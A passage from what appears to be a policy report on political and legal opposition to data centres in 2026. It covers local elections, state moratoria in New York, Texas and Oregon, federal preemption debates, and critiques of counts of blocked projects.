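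Jefferson's biggest leads came in the western parts of the county, where data centres had the most effect (Kiser 2023, *Gainesville, Brentsville absentee voters fueled Jefferson’s upset win*). This makes it more likely that data centres influenced the result, although voters in the west may also have differed in other ways. The Republican candidate, Jeanine Lawson, also opposed the project, so neither major-party candidate in November supported it. Lawson had approved earlier data centres before public opinion turned (Bristow Beat, *Deshundra Jefferson Wins Victory Over Ann Wheeler*).

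The outgoing board still passed the rezonings in December 2023, weeks before Jefferson took over, by 4–3 with one abstention. Opponents sued, and on 31 March 2026 the Virginia Court of Appeals voided the rezonings because the county had not properly advertised the proposal or made its text available. The new board then voted unanimously not to appeal. This account comes from the American Battlefield Trust's *A Win for Historic Manassas Battlefield and Nearby Residents*. The Trust was one of the plaintiffs, but its opinion of the project does not affect the sequence of votes and rulings. The lawsuit and the election were more effective together than either would have been alone, because the lawsuit defeated the rezonings and the election determined whether the county would keep defending them.

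Similar upsets followed in Minnesota in November 2026. In Pine Island, a town of 4,000, the corporate pilot Mark Lang won two-thirds of the vote against an interim mayor who supported a Google data centre. In Hermantown, opponents of another Google project won two council seats and outpolled an incumbent who had voted for the project the week before. Many voters told MPR News that they objected mainly to the secrecy (*Data center backlash ousts incumbents in some Minnesota towns*, 2026). Lang said that "a lot of people aren't really against data centers" but resented being left out.

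Cases of councillors losing their seats after backing a data centre are easy to find because journalists report them. Nobody appears to have counted the councillors who voted for one and kept their seats. Local incumbents also lose over taxes, schools and personal quarrels. A proper test would compare re-election rates for councillors on each side of data centre votes, ideally within the same council. If those who voted yes did no worse, that would be evidence against the idea that voters punish them, even if many had lost.

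#### Allies at higher levels

The November elections also brought opponents into more powerful offices. In Texas, the incoming senator, James Talarico, had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had pressed her opponent to impose a moratorium until the legislature could act, and the incoming agriculture commissioner has promised to support communities fighting projects, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers".

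It is much less clear whether the issue won them these races. Democrats gained at least 262 state legislative seats nationwide, so their candidates did well whatever they said about data centres. After the November 2025 elections, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll showed whether the subject had influenced voters. In a 2026 NBC exit poll, 56% of voters described AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters can call something a major factor even if it didn't change their choice.

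Officials responded quickly. Three days after the election, Boise's mayor proposed a pause on very large data centres, and the council approved it on 10 November. Edmond's council extended its own pause to June 2027 on 9 November, but that would have happened anyway because the existing pause needed renewing. Boise is the more interesting case because the city had no applications for a very large data centre that could explain its pause.

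### The same dispute in other countries

Other countries offer a rough test because similar projects met different political systems there. Opposition went furthest in the Netherlands. In Zeewolde, a scheduled local election came three months after the council approved Meta's data centre, and the state owned some of the land Meta needed. The government could also turn the local complaint into a national rule. In February 2022 it used planning law to halt new hyperscale data centres, defined as those over 10 hectares and 70 megawatts, for nine months. It later made the restriction permanent, except in two northern areas that already had large data centres.

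Ireland, by contrast, restricted data centres because of their electricity use, which had reached more than a fifth of the country's metered total by 2023. In 2021 the energy regulator told the grid operator to consider whether each new connection would strain the system, and in practice the operator stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin. When councillors in South Dublin voted in 2022 to exclude new data centres from their development plan, a national minister ordered them to reverse the decision. The pause on new connections ended in December 2025, when the regulator adopted a policy that lets data centres connect if they provide generation or storage to match their demand and, over time, get most of their electricity from new renewable sources.

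The Irish pause is evidence that a country may limit data centres even when opponents have no political opening, since a shortage of grid capacity was enough to cause it. But a restriction based on a technical problem can end once the regulator finds a technical solution, and Irish opponents had no vote they could use to prolong the pause.

In Chile, opponents used the courts. Google received an environmental permit in 2020 for a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, that would have taken up to 169 litres of groundwater a second during a long drought. Opponents challenged the permit, and in February 2024 the city's environmental court partly overturned it and required a new assessment that took account of the effect of climate change on the aquifer. Google then said it would restart the application with air cooling, which needs far less water. Opponents could use the court to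 challenge Google's water use but not whether Chile should host data centres, and the government meanwhile published a national plan to attract more of them.

Kitschelt's distinction helps to explain the different results. The Dutch government was open to a local protest and could impose a national limit. Ireland's government could impose limits but gave local opponents little influence over them. Chile's courts could send a project back for redesign. In the United States, thousands of local governments have power over land and can refuse projects, but no national authority has turned their refusals into a common limit. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* similarly found that, for anti-nuclear campaigns in 18 wealthy countries, the openings that mattered depended on what a movement wanted. A court may be enough for opponents who want a cleaner data centre, but blocking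 one entirely requires a government willing to refuse it.

The comparison is only suggestive. Three countries with well-known disputes are a small and selective group, and they differ in water, wealth and electricity supply as well as politics.

### How the opening could close

Opposition in the United States depends partly on its appeal to both parties, which may not last. Democrats campaigned against data centres in Texas and Ohio, and the Trump administration has made AI infrastructure a priority. If voters start to see opposition as a Democratic cause, Republican towns like Trenton may become less willing to support it. Some Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, have criticised the build-out, which makes a clear split along party lines less likely. Local ballot questions also carry no party label. The first sign of a split would be a growing gap between Republican and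 Democratic places in votes on similar measures, and there is little sign of one in Miklian's November results.

Industry spending has not yet had much visible effect on voters, and the earlier advertising campaigns did not prevent the November defeats. Spending may be more effective in procedural disputes. In Marana, the group that filed the petition asked to withdraw it, and when the town refused, a property company sued to force the withdrawal. Another residents' group sued to stop the withdrawal. Few local groups can afford many such disputes.

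Better offers could change more minds. Rogelberg reports that OpenAI and other companies responded to the new restrictions by promising benefits to host communities. Some of the November measures suggest that voters would consider good terms. In Ohio, Perry voted to require financial guarantees from hyperscale developers that seek certain tax incentives, and Grove City voted to require public approval and enforceable standards for the largest projects. Neither measure bans data centres outright. But money does not guarantee lasting goodwill. Loudoun County earned more from data centres than almost anywhere else, yet it now requires special approval for them.

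Developers might best persuade voters like those in Pine Island by offering to end secrecy, which would cost little money but give opponents more time to organise.

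## Federal, state and local power over data centres

A developer that cannot persuade a town can ask the state or federal government to overrule it. Its chances depend on which powers each government holds. No single government grants all the permits, so a refusal at any level can stop a project. To force a project through, a higher government has to take away the lower one's right to refuse, which usually requires a new law.

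### Who decides what

Towns and counties control land use because their states let them. The US Constitution does not mention local governments, and the Supreme Court held in *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907) that a state can expand, reduce or abolish its cities' powers. Many state constitutions now guarantee cities some self-government, known as "home rule", but a legislature can usually override a zoning ordinance if it does so clearly.

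States also regulate the electricity that homes and businesses buy. Lawson and colleagues explain that in the early 1900s, states gave each utility a monopoly in its own area. In return, the utility had to serve everyone there and get a state regulator's approval for its rates. A utility therefore cannot easily refuse to serve a data centre on the grounds that neighbours object, but the regulator can decide how much the data centre pays towards new power lines. The Federal Power Act also leaves states to make most decisions about where power plants go.

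The main federal body is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets and transmission between states. Its authority does not cover most of Texas, whose grid is largely separate from its neighbours'.

The federal government also controls federal land, where it does not need a county's zoning approval. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* notes that state and local taxes do not apply to public land, so a neighbouring county could get the traffic and power lines without the revenue. The institute wants Congress to make developers pay an amount equal to the lost taxes.

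### Preemption and the fracking precedent

Preemption means that a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to decide. A legislature can do this expressly in a statute. Courts can also infer it, for example when nobody could obey both governments' laws. Preemption can also be partial. The federal Clean Air Act, for example, sets minimum standards and generally lets states adopt stricter ones.

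States' power to override local decisions can work for or against data centres. A 2025 West Virginia law bars counties and municipalities from limiting them "in any way", and the legislature justified it partly by competition with China, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. A statewide ban would prevent a town that wanted a data centre from having one.

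The fight over fracking is the closest recent precedent, and it ended in opposite ways in New York and Texas. The Slottjes' advice to New York towns depended on how courts would read a sentence of state law that overrode local laws "relating to the regulation" of the oil and gas industry. They argued that towns could not regulate how companies drilled but could still use zoning to decide whether drilling was allowed at all. A gas company sued the town of Dryden over its ban, and a farm that had leased its land for drilling sued Middlefield over its own. On 30 June 2014 the state's highest court upheld both bans, five to two.

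Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a statewide ban on fracking that December, after a review of the health risks, and the legislature wrote it into law in 2020. Local bans had not forced the decision, but the state's environment commissioner, Joseph Martens, said that they and state restrictions had already put much of the gas out of reach, which weakened the economic case for allowing fracking.

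Voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking in November 2014 by about 59% to 41%. An oil and gas trade association and the state's land office sued the next day, but the legislature acted before the courts ruled. In May 2015 Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 40, which reserves the regulation of oil and gas to the state and lets cities set only "commercially reasonable" limits on surface matters such as noise and traffic. Denton repealed its ban that June.

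Local feeling was strong in both states, and the outcome in each depended on the wording of state law and what state leaders wanted. Texas leaders had good reasons to protect gas, because the state owned mineral rights that helped to pay for its schools and many landowners collected royalties. A data centre, by contrast, gives a few landowners a large one-off gain when they sell. States had also regulated drilling for decades, so gas companies could argue that existing law already overrode the towns' rules. Few states have a comparable law on data centres, so elsewhere a developer would first need the legislature to pass one.

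### What the states did in 2026

At the start of the year, few legislators seemed willing to pause data centres statewide. MultiState counted 14 moratorium bills in 11 states, with sponsors from both parties, but none had passed a chamber. By August, legislators had introduced such bills in at least 15 states, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

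Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium on data centres. Its legislature passed one that would have covered data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She said she would have signed the bill if it had made an exception for one data centre that already had approval.

#### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it that month, but on 14 July she issued an executive order that made New York the first state to pause large data centres. The state had previously imposed a two-year moratorium on new cryptocurrency mines in 2022.

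New York's executive order is narrower than the bill, as Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) and DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explain.

| | Legislature's bill | Governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 megawatts or more | 50 megawatts or more |
| Length | One year | Until the state finishes an environmental review |
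| What stops | State permits for new large data centres | Discretionary permits from the state's environmental agency, for new buildings and expansions |
| Projects it spares | Those already under construction | Those whose applications the agency had already judged complete |
| Exempt uses | Manufacturing, research, education and medical care | The same |

The bill also contained lasting obligations that the order lacks, including renewable energy and labour rules for data centres of 5 megawatts or more, and payments to host communities from the largest projects.

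Hochul described the pause as lasting about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline. The state's utility department must hold a technical conference by 31 December 2026 on connecting large users, and publish detailed proposals by 12 February 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, 2026). Hochul also wants the legislature to repeal the sales tax exemptions for large data centres (Stanciuc, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*, 2026). In May, nearly 12 gigawatts of projects were waiting to join the state's grid, more than 8 gigawatts of which had entered the queue in 2025.

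New York's order does not affect local permits. A town can still approve or refuse a data centre, but a developer with the town's approval may have to wait for the state's permission too. The order therefore does not strictly preempt towns, though it has much the same effect on a town that wants the project. Towns that don't want one are unaffected.

#### Texas and Oregon

On 5 August Aton reported that governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to follow New York. But on 3 August Abbott, who had signed the law that overrode Denton, had ordered the Texas utility commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, to stop approving data centres for connection until they had audited every one in the queue.

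The size of that queue helps to explain the order. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) reports that the queue held about 1,800 projects asking for 474 gigawatts, more than five times Texas's record peak demand. Data centres made up about 90% of the queue. When the state asked 377 companies for details of their plans, 28 replied.

Depp, who argues for leaving such decisions to markets, thinks the freeze was a mistake because it treats serious and speculative projects alike. He would have regulators require deposits, proof that a developer controls its site, and minimum payments for reserved power. They would also drop any project that missed its deadlines. These are sensible ways to shorten a queue. An audit could also separate serious projects from speculative ones, so the disagreement is mostly about whether all projects should wait while the state carries it out.

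Texas acted through the grid because its counties have little control over land use and the state has no general zoning power that a governor could use instead. Lawmakers had already done so in 2025, when they gave grid operators the power to disconnect data centres in an emergency.

Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered a pause on data centre permits, and the city of Umatilla opposed it. More than 20 data centres are operating or under development there, about a fifth of the state's industry. In October five of the six council members voted to declare a state of emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss", which Oregon law allows. The resolution also authorised the city manager to seek a remedy in court. Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) reports no known earlier case of a local government threatening to sue over a statewide pause.

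The emergency was partly a legal device. City staff told the council that the city's reserves were healthy, though they feared that the pause would complicate borrowing for a new police station. Umatilla's complaint still matters to people who defend local restrictions because they think communities should choose for themselves. By that principle, a town that has built its budget on data centres should be free to accept more. One reply is that a data centre's demand for power affects customers far beyond the town, but that argument also gives a state a reason to overrule a town that refuses data centres.

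#### Taxes, rates and local consent

Arizona halted tax breaks for data centres but did not stop their permits, so developers can still build there but have less reason to choose it over other states. According to The Regulatory Review, 38 states offer data centres some kind of tax incentive, so developers can look for better terms elsewhere.

Other states have strengthened the position of local governments. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro offered faster permits, tax incentives and state support to developers who met his standards on energy, labour and community benefits. The state House voted 134–68 in June to write the standards into law, but the Senate did not act, and Shapiro then signed an executive order. *Data center moratoriums are sweeping the nation* (Crimmins, 2026) reports him saying that a developer who could not get the host community "to say 'yes'" would not have the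 state's support either. Pennsylvania's courts do not let towns impose moratoria, so the order gives towns leverage they could not have claimed themselves. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, South Dakota rejected a moratorium, required large data centres to cover their own costs, and confirmed that local governments could regulate or block them.

State regulators can also protect other customers without a pause. Depp cites a count of at least 38 special electricity tariffs for very large users, 30 of them introduced since the start of 2025. These typically require a data centre to sign a long contract and pay for the power it reserves, even if it doesn't use it. The case for them depends more on forecasts than on past prices. Lawson and colleagues describe Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research that found electricity prices generally fell from 2019 to 2025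 in the states where data centre demand grew most. One explanation is that utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. But a study led by North Carolina State University projects that data centres and cryptocurrency mines could raise average electricity costs by 6% to 29%, because demand is now growing faster than supply in some regions.

### What Washington has done

President Trump has supported data centres more consistently than most governors. In July 2025 he signed an order to speed up their federal permits and have the Commerce Department offer financial support to qualifying projects. The Environmental Protection Agency responded by giving data centres priority and publishing guidance on air permits. But the order does not override state permits, zoning or energy rules, as MultiState notes. So a faster federal process removes only a small part of the delay.

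His administration has also tried to reduce the opposition. In March 2026 Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies promise to supply or buy all the power their data centres need and to pay the full cost of the equipment. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI were among the first to sign, and by August the White House listed more than 300 organisations. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, so a resident of Troup County or Boyce cannot sue a company for breaking it. It also does not cover noise, water or secrecy.

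FERC has gone further on connections to the grid. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary told FERC to write rules that would let large users connect promptly. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the regional grid operators it regulates to show that their rules already dealt with such users or to propose new ones. The extent of its authority here is unsettled because states have traditionally overseen the connection of individual customers. Two Senate bills would confirm that FERC has this power. If it does, faster connections would speed up the slowest step in development, but they would not overturn a local refusal to rezone land.

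Federal regulators can also place burdens on data centres. Some data centres in Virginia and Texas have disconnected from the grid without warning, which can damage equipment. The body that sets reliability standards expects to propose requirements for data centres by the end of 2026.

#### Bills in Congress

Congress has discussed data centres at length but passed little legislation on them. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas proposed the DATA Act, which would reduce federal regulation of data centres that produce their own power but leave zoning unchanged. Foley Hoag's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* points out that the bill assumes power systems with no connection to the grid. Such systems would avoid arguments about who pays for new power lines, but most developers want a grid connection, and an off-grid power plant can be a bigger nuisance to its neighbours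 than a substation.

Other bills are meant to keep data centres' costs off other customers' electricity bills. In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved one of at least a dozen such bills, the Ratepayer Protection Act. By September the House was preparing to take up a bill of this kind, and Datoc and Green (2026) wrote in *House bill would shield consumers from energy costs tied to data centers* that both parties were facing voters' anger. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have gone furthest against the industry by proposing a national halt.

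Attempts to shield developers have met resistance even among Republicans. The House Judiciary Committee withdrew the Protect American AI Act, which would have limited lawsuits over data centres' environmental reviews. Thomas Massie, a Republican on the committee, had said he would vote against it "because no industry deserves special treatment under the law", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

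The most serious attempt at federal preemption came in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. The Center for American Progress Action said some of the bill's wording probably applied only to data centres, and the National Conference of State Legislatures warned that states could lose control over data centre permits. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

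When Trump returned to preemption in December 2025, he exempted data centre laws from the federal AI law he asked his officials to draft. But the same order told agencies to find funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", and that part has no exception for data centres. Food & Water Watch's *Trump's Latest Attack on Communities Facing Data Centers* reports that 36 state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose preemption.

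### Could Washington override local bans?

Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that Trump already has the legal tools to override state moratoria on data centres and should use them quickly. On the opposing side, AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* asks Congress to make clear that a president cannot use emergency powers to override local zoning.

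Two existing laws look most promising for this purpose, but neither fits well. Under the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can issue temporary emergency orders to keep the grid reliable. In May 2026 the Energy Department used this power to let PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, make data centres run their backup generators as a last resort. Forcing a county to allow a new data centre would be very different from directing existing ones during a shortage. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct companies to put defence needs first. A House bill would amend it to speed up AI projects, which suggests that the bill's sponsor doubts the current act is enough.

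Courts would probably be sceptical too. They generally assume that Congress has not displaced a traditional state power such as land use unless it clearly says so. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. A president who tried to cancel a county's moratorium would face a similar objection.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is an example of a clear statement from Congress. Mobile phone companies needed thousands of towers, and many towns were refusing or delaying them. Congress left zoning decisions to local governments but set limits on those decisions. A local government may not ban wireless service or discriminate unreasonably between companies. It must decide within a reasonable time and give any refusal in writing, supported by substantial evidence. It may not refuse a tower because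 of radio emissions that meet federal standards. A company that thinks a town has broken these rules has 30 days to sue.

A similar law for data centres might forbid outright bans, set a deadline for decisions and stop towns from refusing a project over noise if it met a federal noise limit. Such a law would override many of the restrictions adopted in 2026. But a town could still refuse a particular site if it had good evidence, so opponents would have a strong reason to hire their own engineers.

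Congress probably has the power to pass a law overriding state and local limits on data centres. A Congressional Research Service analysis published on 3 September 2026 concludes, according to a summary by Legis1, that Congress could regulate the siting and design of data centres under its power over interstate commerce, because they are part of the internet. No court has ruled on this. Congress could remove state and local limits broadly, or only where they differ from a federal standard. It could not order state officials to issue permits, because the Constitution does not let it command state governments, but it could give developers a right that courts would enforce. It could also attach conditions to federal grants if those conditions were clear, related to the purpose of the money and not so harsh that states had no real choice.

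A Bloomberg Law article summarised by the law firm Bracewell (2026) cites gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents. Federal approval of pipelines has long overridden local zoning. For power lines, Congress gave FERC a limited power in 2005 to approve projects that states had held up, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that FERC could not use it where a state had simply refused, and Congress did not close that gap until 2021. Pipelines and power lines cross state borders, so one state's refusal can cut off customers in another. The argument that a single refusal harms the whole country is weaker for a data centre, which sits in one county and can usually be built elsewhere.

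### Will higher governments rescue projects?

In *Federalism Will Save the Data Centers* (2026), published by the libertarian magazine Reason, Christian Britschgi doubts that states will override local opposition to data centres. Supporters of new housing have learned to bypass local councils, which face pressure from neighbours, and appeal to state legislators, who care more about growth. Several states have therefore overridden local limits on flats and backyard homes. Britschgi argues that this will not work for data centres because they are unpopular everywhere, and that states and localities are now both cracking down on them.

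The events of 2026 mostly support him. New York, Oregon and Texas have quite different politics, and all three paused data centres within a few months. Housing also has a constituency that data centres lack. People who need homes vote in the state where those homes would be built, so a legislator can win votes by overruling a suburb. AI users are spread across the world, and few would notice if a data centre went to another state.

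West Virginia is a clear exception, and some other states are going part of the way by making local governments process applications faster and limiting the grounds on which they can refuse. The pauses could lead to more approvals later, since New York and Texas plan to restart once they have new rules or a cleaner queue. A state that has set its own standards for noise, water and electricity costs could then argue that towns no longer need theirs, much as Texas did with gas in 2015. Opponents who support a state moratorium may therefore help the state gain the power to overrule them later. This has not happened yet, and Pennsylvania is moving the other way by giving local consent more weight.

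Developers may do better in court. WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026) calls lawsuits over rules that single out data centres "a sure bet", and expects some to challenge the special electricity rates. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) lists vested rights, existing contracts and the limits of the governor's authority as possible grounds for challenging Hochul's order, though nobody had done so when it was written in July. Successful lawsuits could let particular projects go ahead or overturn a badly drafted moratorium, but they would not give developers a general right to build.

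Britschgi sees some remaining support for data centres in Washington because of the race with China. *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump demanded that Hochul reverse her order the day after she signed it, and that she refused within hours. In August he said that communities which reject data centres would "end up being backwards and poor", but neither statement changed anyone's legal position.

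Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The new Senate will include Sherrod Brown and James Talarico, who both campaigned against data centres or their tax breaks. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, so a preemption law would need support from both parties. Some Democrats are sympathetic to the industry. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, for example, has said he refuses "to help hand the lead in AI to China". But it is easier for senators to oppose a national halt than to overrule their own voters. A Republican senator from Ohio who voted for preemption would be overruling voters in Trenton, where Trump and the campaign against data centres each won more than three-quarters of the vote.

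## Blocked, delayed, moved or approved on conditions

The fate of a data centre is harder to establish than the date of a moratorium, a ballot result or a governor's order. A developer that loses a vote can sue, wait for a new council, come back with a smaller plan or buy land in another county. A withdrawal that residents celebrate may turn out to be temporary, and a project they have stopped fighting may later collapse.

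Miklian distinguishes five outcomes and lists the records that would verify each. His outcomes don't include displacement, where a refused project is built elsewhere, so the table adds it. He does say that following a firm's later proposals would show who faces the next one.

| Outcome | What happened | Records that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory adoption | A local government adopted a restriction | The dated ordinance or policy |
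| Binding coverage | The restriction applies to this particular project | The authority's boundaries, the site's location, the uses covered, effective dates, exemptions and the date of the developer's application |
| Delay | The project reached some stage later than it would have | Dated milestones, compared with those of similar projects |
| Permanent prevention | The developer abandoned the development | The project's history over a long follow-up |
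| Conditional approval | Officials approved it on changed terms | Documents that set out the new terms |
| Displacement | The developer or its customer built the capacity elsewhere | The same customer, a similar size, and evidence that the company chose the second site because of the refusal |

A moratorium alone proves only that a government has adopted a restriction. Permanent prevention is the hardest outcome to prove, since a developer can always return. Google's planned data centre in Luxembourg, which Miklian mentions, stayed suspended for years while the company kept the option to build.

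One project can also have several outcomes over time. In Warrenton, Virginia, town staff approved Amazon's site plan in April 2024 with 27 conditions. Opponents sued, and a court halted the project for at least a year. By November 2024, voters had removed every council member who supported it. The project could be classed as a conditional approval, a delay or a probable defeat, depending on the date.

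### How Data Center Watch counts

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a 10a Labs project. Its analysts search local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. Its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* defines a project as blocked if officials refuse it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition, and as delayed if something has disrupted its timetable and the developer is still seeking approval.

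Data Center Watch reclassifies a blocked project as delayed if the developer revives it. If the developer instead proposes something similar nearby, the new plan counts as a separate project and the old one remains blocked, so the blocked total includes projects that moved.

The first total, to March 2025, was $64 billion, of which $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion delayed. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* added 20 projects worth $98 billion in about three months. For all of 2025, its *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gives at least $156 billion, but also $152 billion elsewhere on the same page. Fortune (2026) reports the 2025 total as 48 projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*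 (2026).

These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The $98 billion is part of the 2025 total, and the first report also covers the opening months of 2025. The average value of a project fell from $4.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to about $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the number of disputes grew much faster than the total value of the projects.

Data Center Watch sells the detailed lists behind its later totals, but its first list is public. That list classed three projects as delayed even though they had been approved by the time it came out. Santa Clara, California, approved one five months after its planning commission had refused a permit, Fort Worth's council approved another two months after the zoning commission voted against it, and Powhatan County, Virginia, approved the third by 3–2. The Prince William Digital Gateway, which at $24.7 billion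 made up more than half of the delayed total, was abandoned. Tom's Hardware reports that Compass, one of its two developers, pulled out after the county stopped defending the rezonings, and that the other, QTS, then dropped the plan.

The dollar figures mostly measure planned rather than committed spending. A developer seeking a rezoning may have paid for little more than a land option and some engineering studies, while the announced value covers a campus that could take a decade to finish. The figures also don't all measure the same thing. For Santa Clara, Data Center Watch used the price of the property, $79 million.

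Data Center Watch itself warns against blaming opposition alone for blocked or delayed projects, because utilities, regulation, incentives and the market also affect them. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, reports the same qualification for the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half the data centre projects due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, partly because of power constraints and shortages of grid equipment. A developer that cannot get a grid connection may well withdraw while residents are protesting, which gives both the developer and the residents reasons to attribute the withdrawal to the protest.

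Much of this detail is lost when others repeat the figures. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* changed "blocked or delayed" to "successfully blocked". A blog post by the cooling company Iceotope, *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)* (2026), went further and described more than 75 projects as "killed".

Counts limited to cancellations are much lower. The data firm Heatmap Pro found 25 in 2025, up from six in 2024 and about half of Data Center Watch's 48 for 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Carbon Direct (2026), a climate company now called Relae, found 46 projects that developers had publicly delayed or cancelled after opposition between January 2024 and May 2026, fewer than Data Center Watch counted in a single quarter. Relae counted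 16 projects stopped by opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion, which happens to match Data Center Watch's first total.

The counts all show that cancellations have increased. Some of the increase was to be expected because developers were proposing and building more, and Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that construction starts are still rising. A better measure would be the share of projects that opponents stop. Data Center Watch reported a similar figure, finding that 66% of the protested projects it tracked in the second quarter of 2025 had been blocked or delayed. But that share leaves out projects nobody protested against,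 and it counts a five-month delay as a success for opponents.

These tallies cannot include data centres that developers never proposed because a county already had a moratorium. If restrictions deter proposals, the totals could fall while the effect of the restrictions grows. That may explain the drop in the second quarter of 2026, but the drop could also reflect the timing of a few very large projects.

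### Do early restrictions stop construction?

Miklian compared construction starts, so he did not have to decide why each project failed. Of the 898 projects whose county and month of announcement he knew, 110 were in counties that adopted a restriction in that month or the five months after it. By October 2026, 18 of those 110 had started construction (16%), compared with 370 of the other 788 (47%).

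Timing explains most of that gap. Developers had announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so those projects had at most ten months to break ground. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and allowed for their reported size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.9. The 95% interval runs from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2.0 points more. Early restrictions may therefore have prevented a start at anywhere from none to about one in six projects. He also tried windows of three, nine and twelve months and other ways of matching the dates. The estimate was for fewer starts each time, but the interval always included zero.

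The table, derived from Miklian's counts, shows what happened to the projects that had not started. "Earlier protest" means that his sources recorded some action by opponents in the county before its first restriction.

| Projects | Started | Cancelled | Announced only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early restriction, earlier protest on record (71) | 17 | 14 | 40 |
| Early restriction, no earlier protest on record (39) | 1 | 10 | 28 |
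| All others (788) | 370 | 71 | 347 |

Developers cancelled 22% of the projects in counties with early restrictions and 9% of the others. The restrictions can't have caused all the cancellations in the first group, because in ten of the 24 cases the cancellation came first. Something else must have ended those projects, perhaps the protest or a problem with the project itself. In six more cases the cancellation and the restriction fell in the same month, and in the other eight the restriction clearly came first. Some of the recorded cancellation dates are only the dates of news reports, so more than ten cancellations may have come before the restriction.

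Matching projects to restrictions by county probably hides part of any real effect. Only 39 of the 175 project-restriction pairs involve a county's own measure, so some of the 110 "restricted" projects were probably never subject to a restriction.

#### Why protest went with more construction

The gap was larger in counties with no recorded protest before the vote, the opposite of what Miklian expected. After his adjustments, projects in those counties were 20.2 percentage points less likely to have started than the 788 others, compared with 1.4 points less likely in counties with an earlier recorded protest. The difference between the two groups is 18.8 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 31.1, so the statistical evidence for it is stronger than for the overall result.

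Exemptions for projects already filed may explain this. A permit application gives residents something definite to oppose, but it also tends to exempt the project from a later moratorium. That is how an expansion by the data centre company DC Blox and an "AI factory" by Nebius escaped Birmingham's moratorium, and how another Nebius project escaped the one in Independence. If so, protest was most common around projects already far enough along to escape a moratorium, and did not itself make construction more likely.

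If a county adopts a new rule before anyone has protested, the developer may not have applied for approval yet, in which case the rule can bind the project.

This is plausible, but Miklian has not tested it directly. A researcher could do so by sorting the 110 projects according to whether the developer had applied before the restriction took effect and whether the site lay inside the restricted area. If exemptions explain the gap, it should appear among projects whose developers had not yet applied, whether or not anybody protested.

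Another possible explanation is missing data. Trackers that miss protests in places with few reporters may also miss construction starts there. That alone could produce a group of projects with no recorded protest and hardly any recorded starts. The group has only 39 projects and one recorded start, so a few corrections would matter. These projects may also have been weaker from the beginning, since developers cancelled a quarter of them.

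### What became of the blocked projects

Data Center Watch classified six projects as blocked in its first list, but three of the six developers returned within months.

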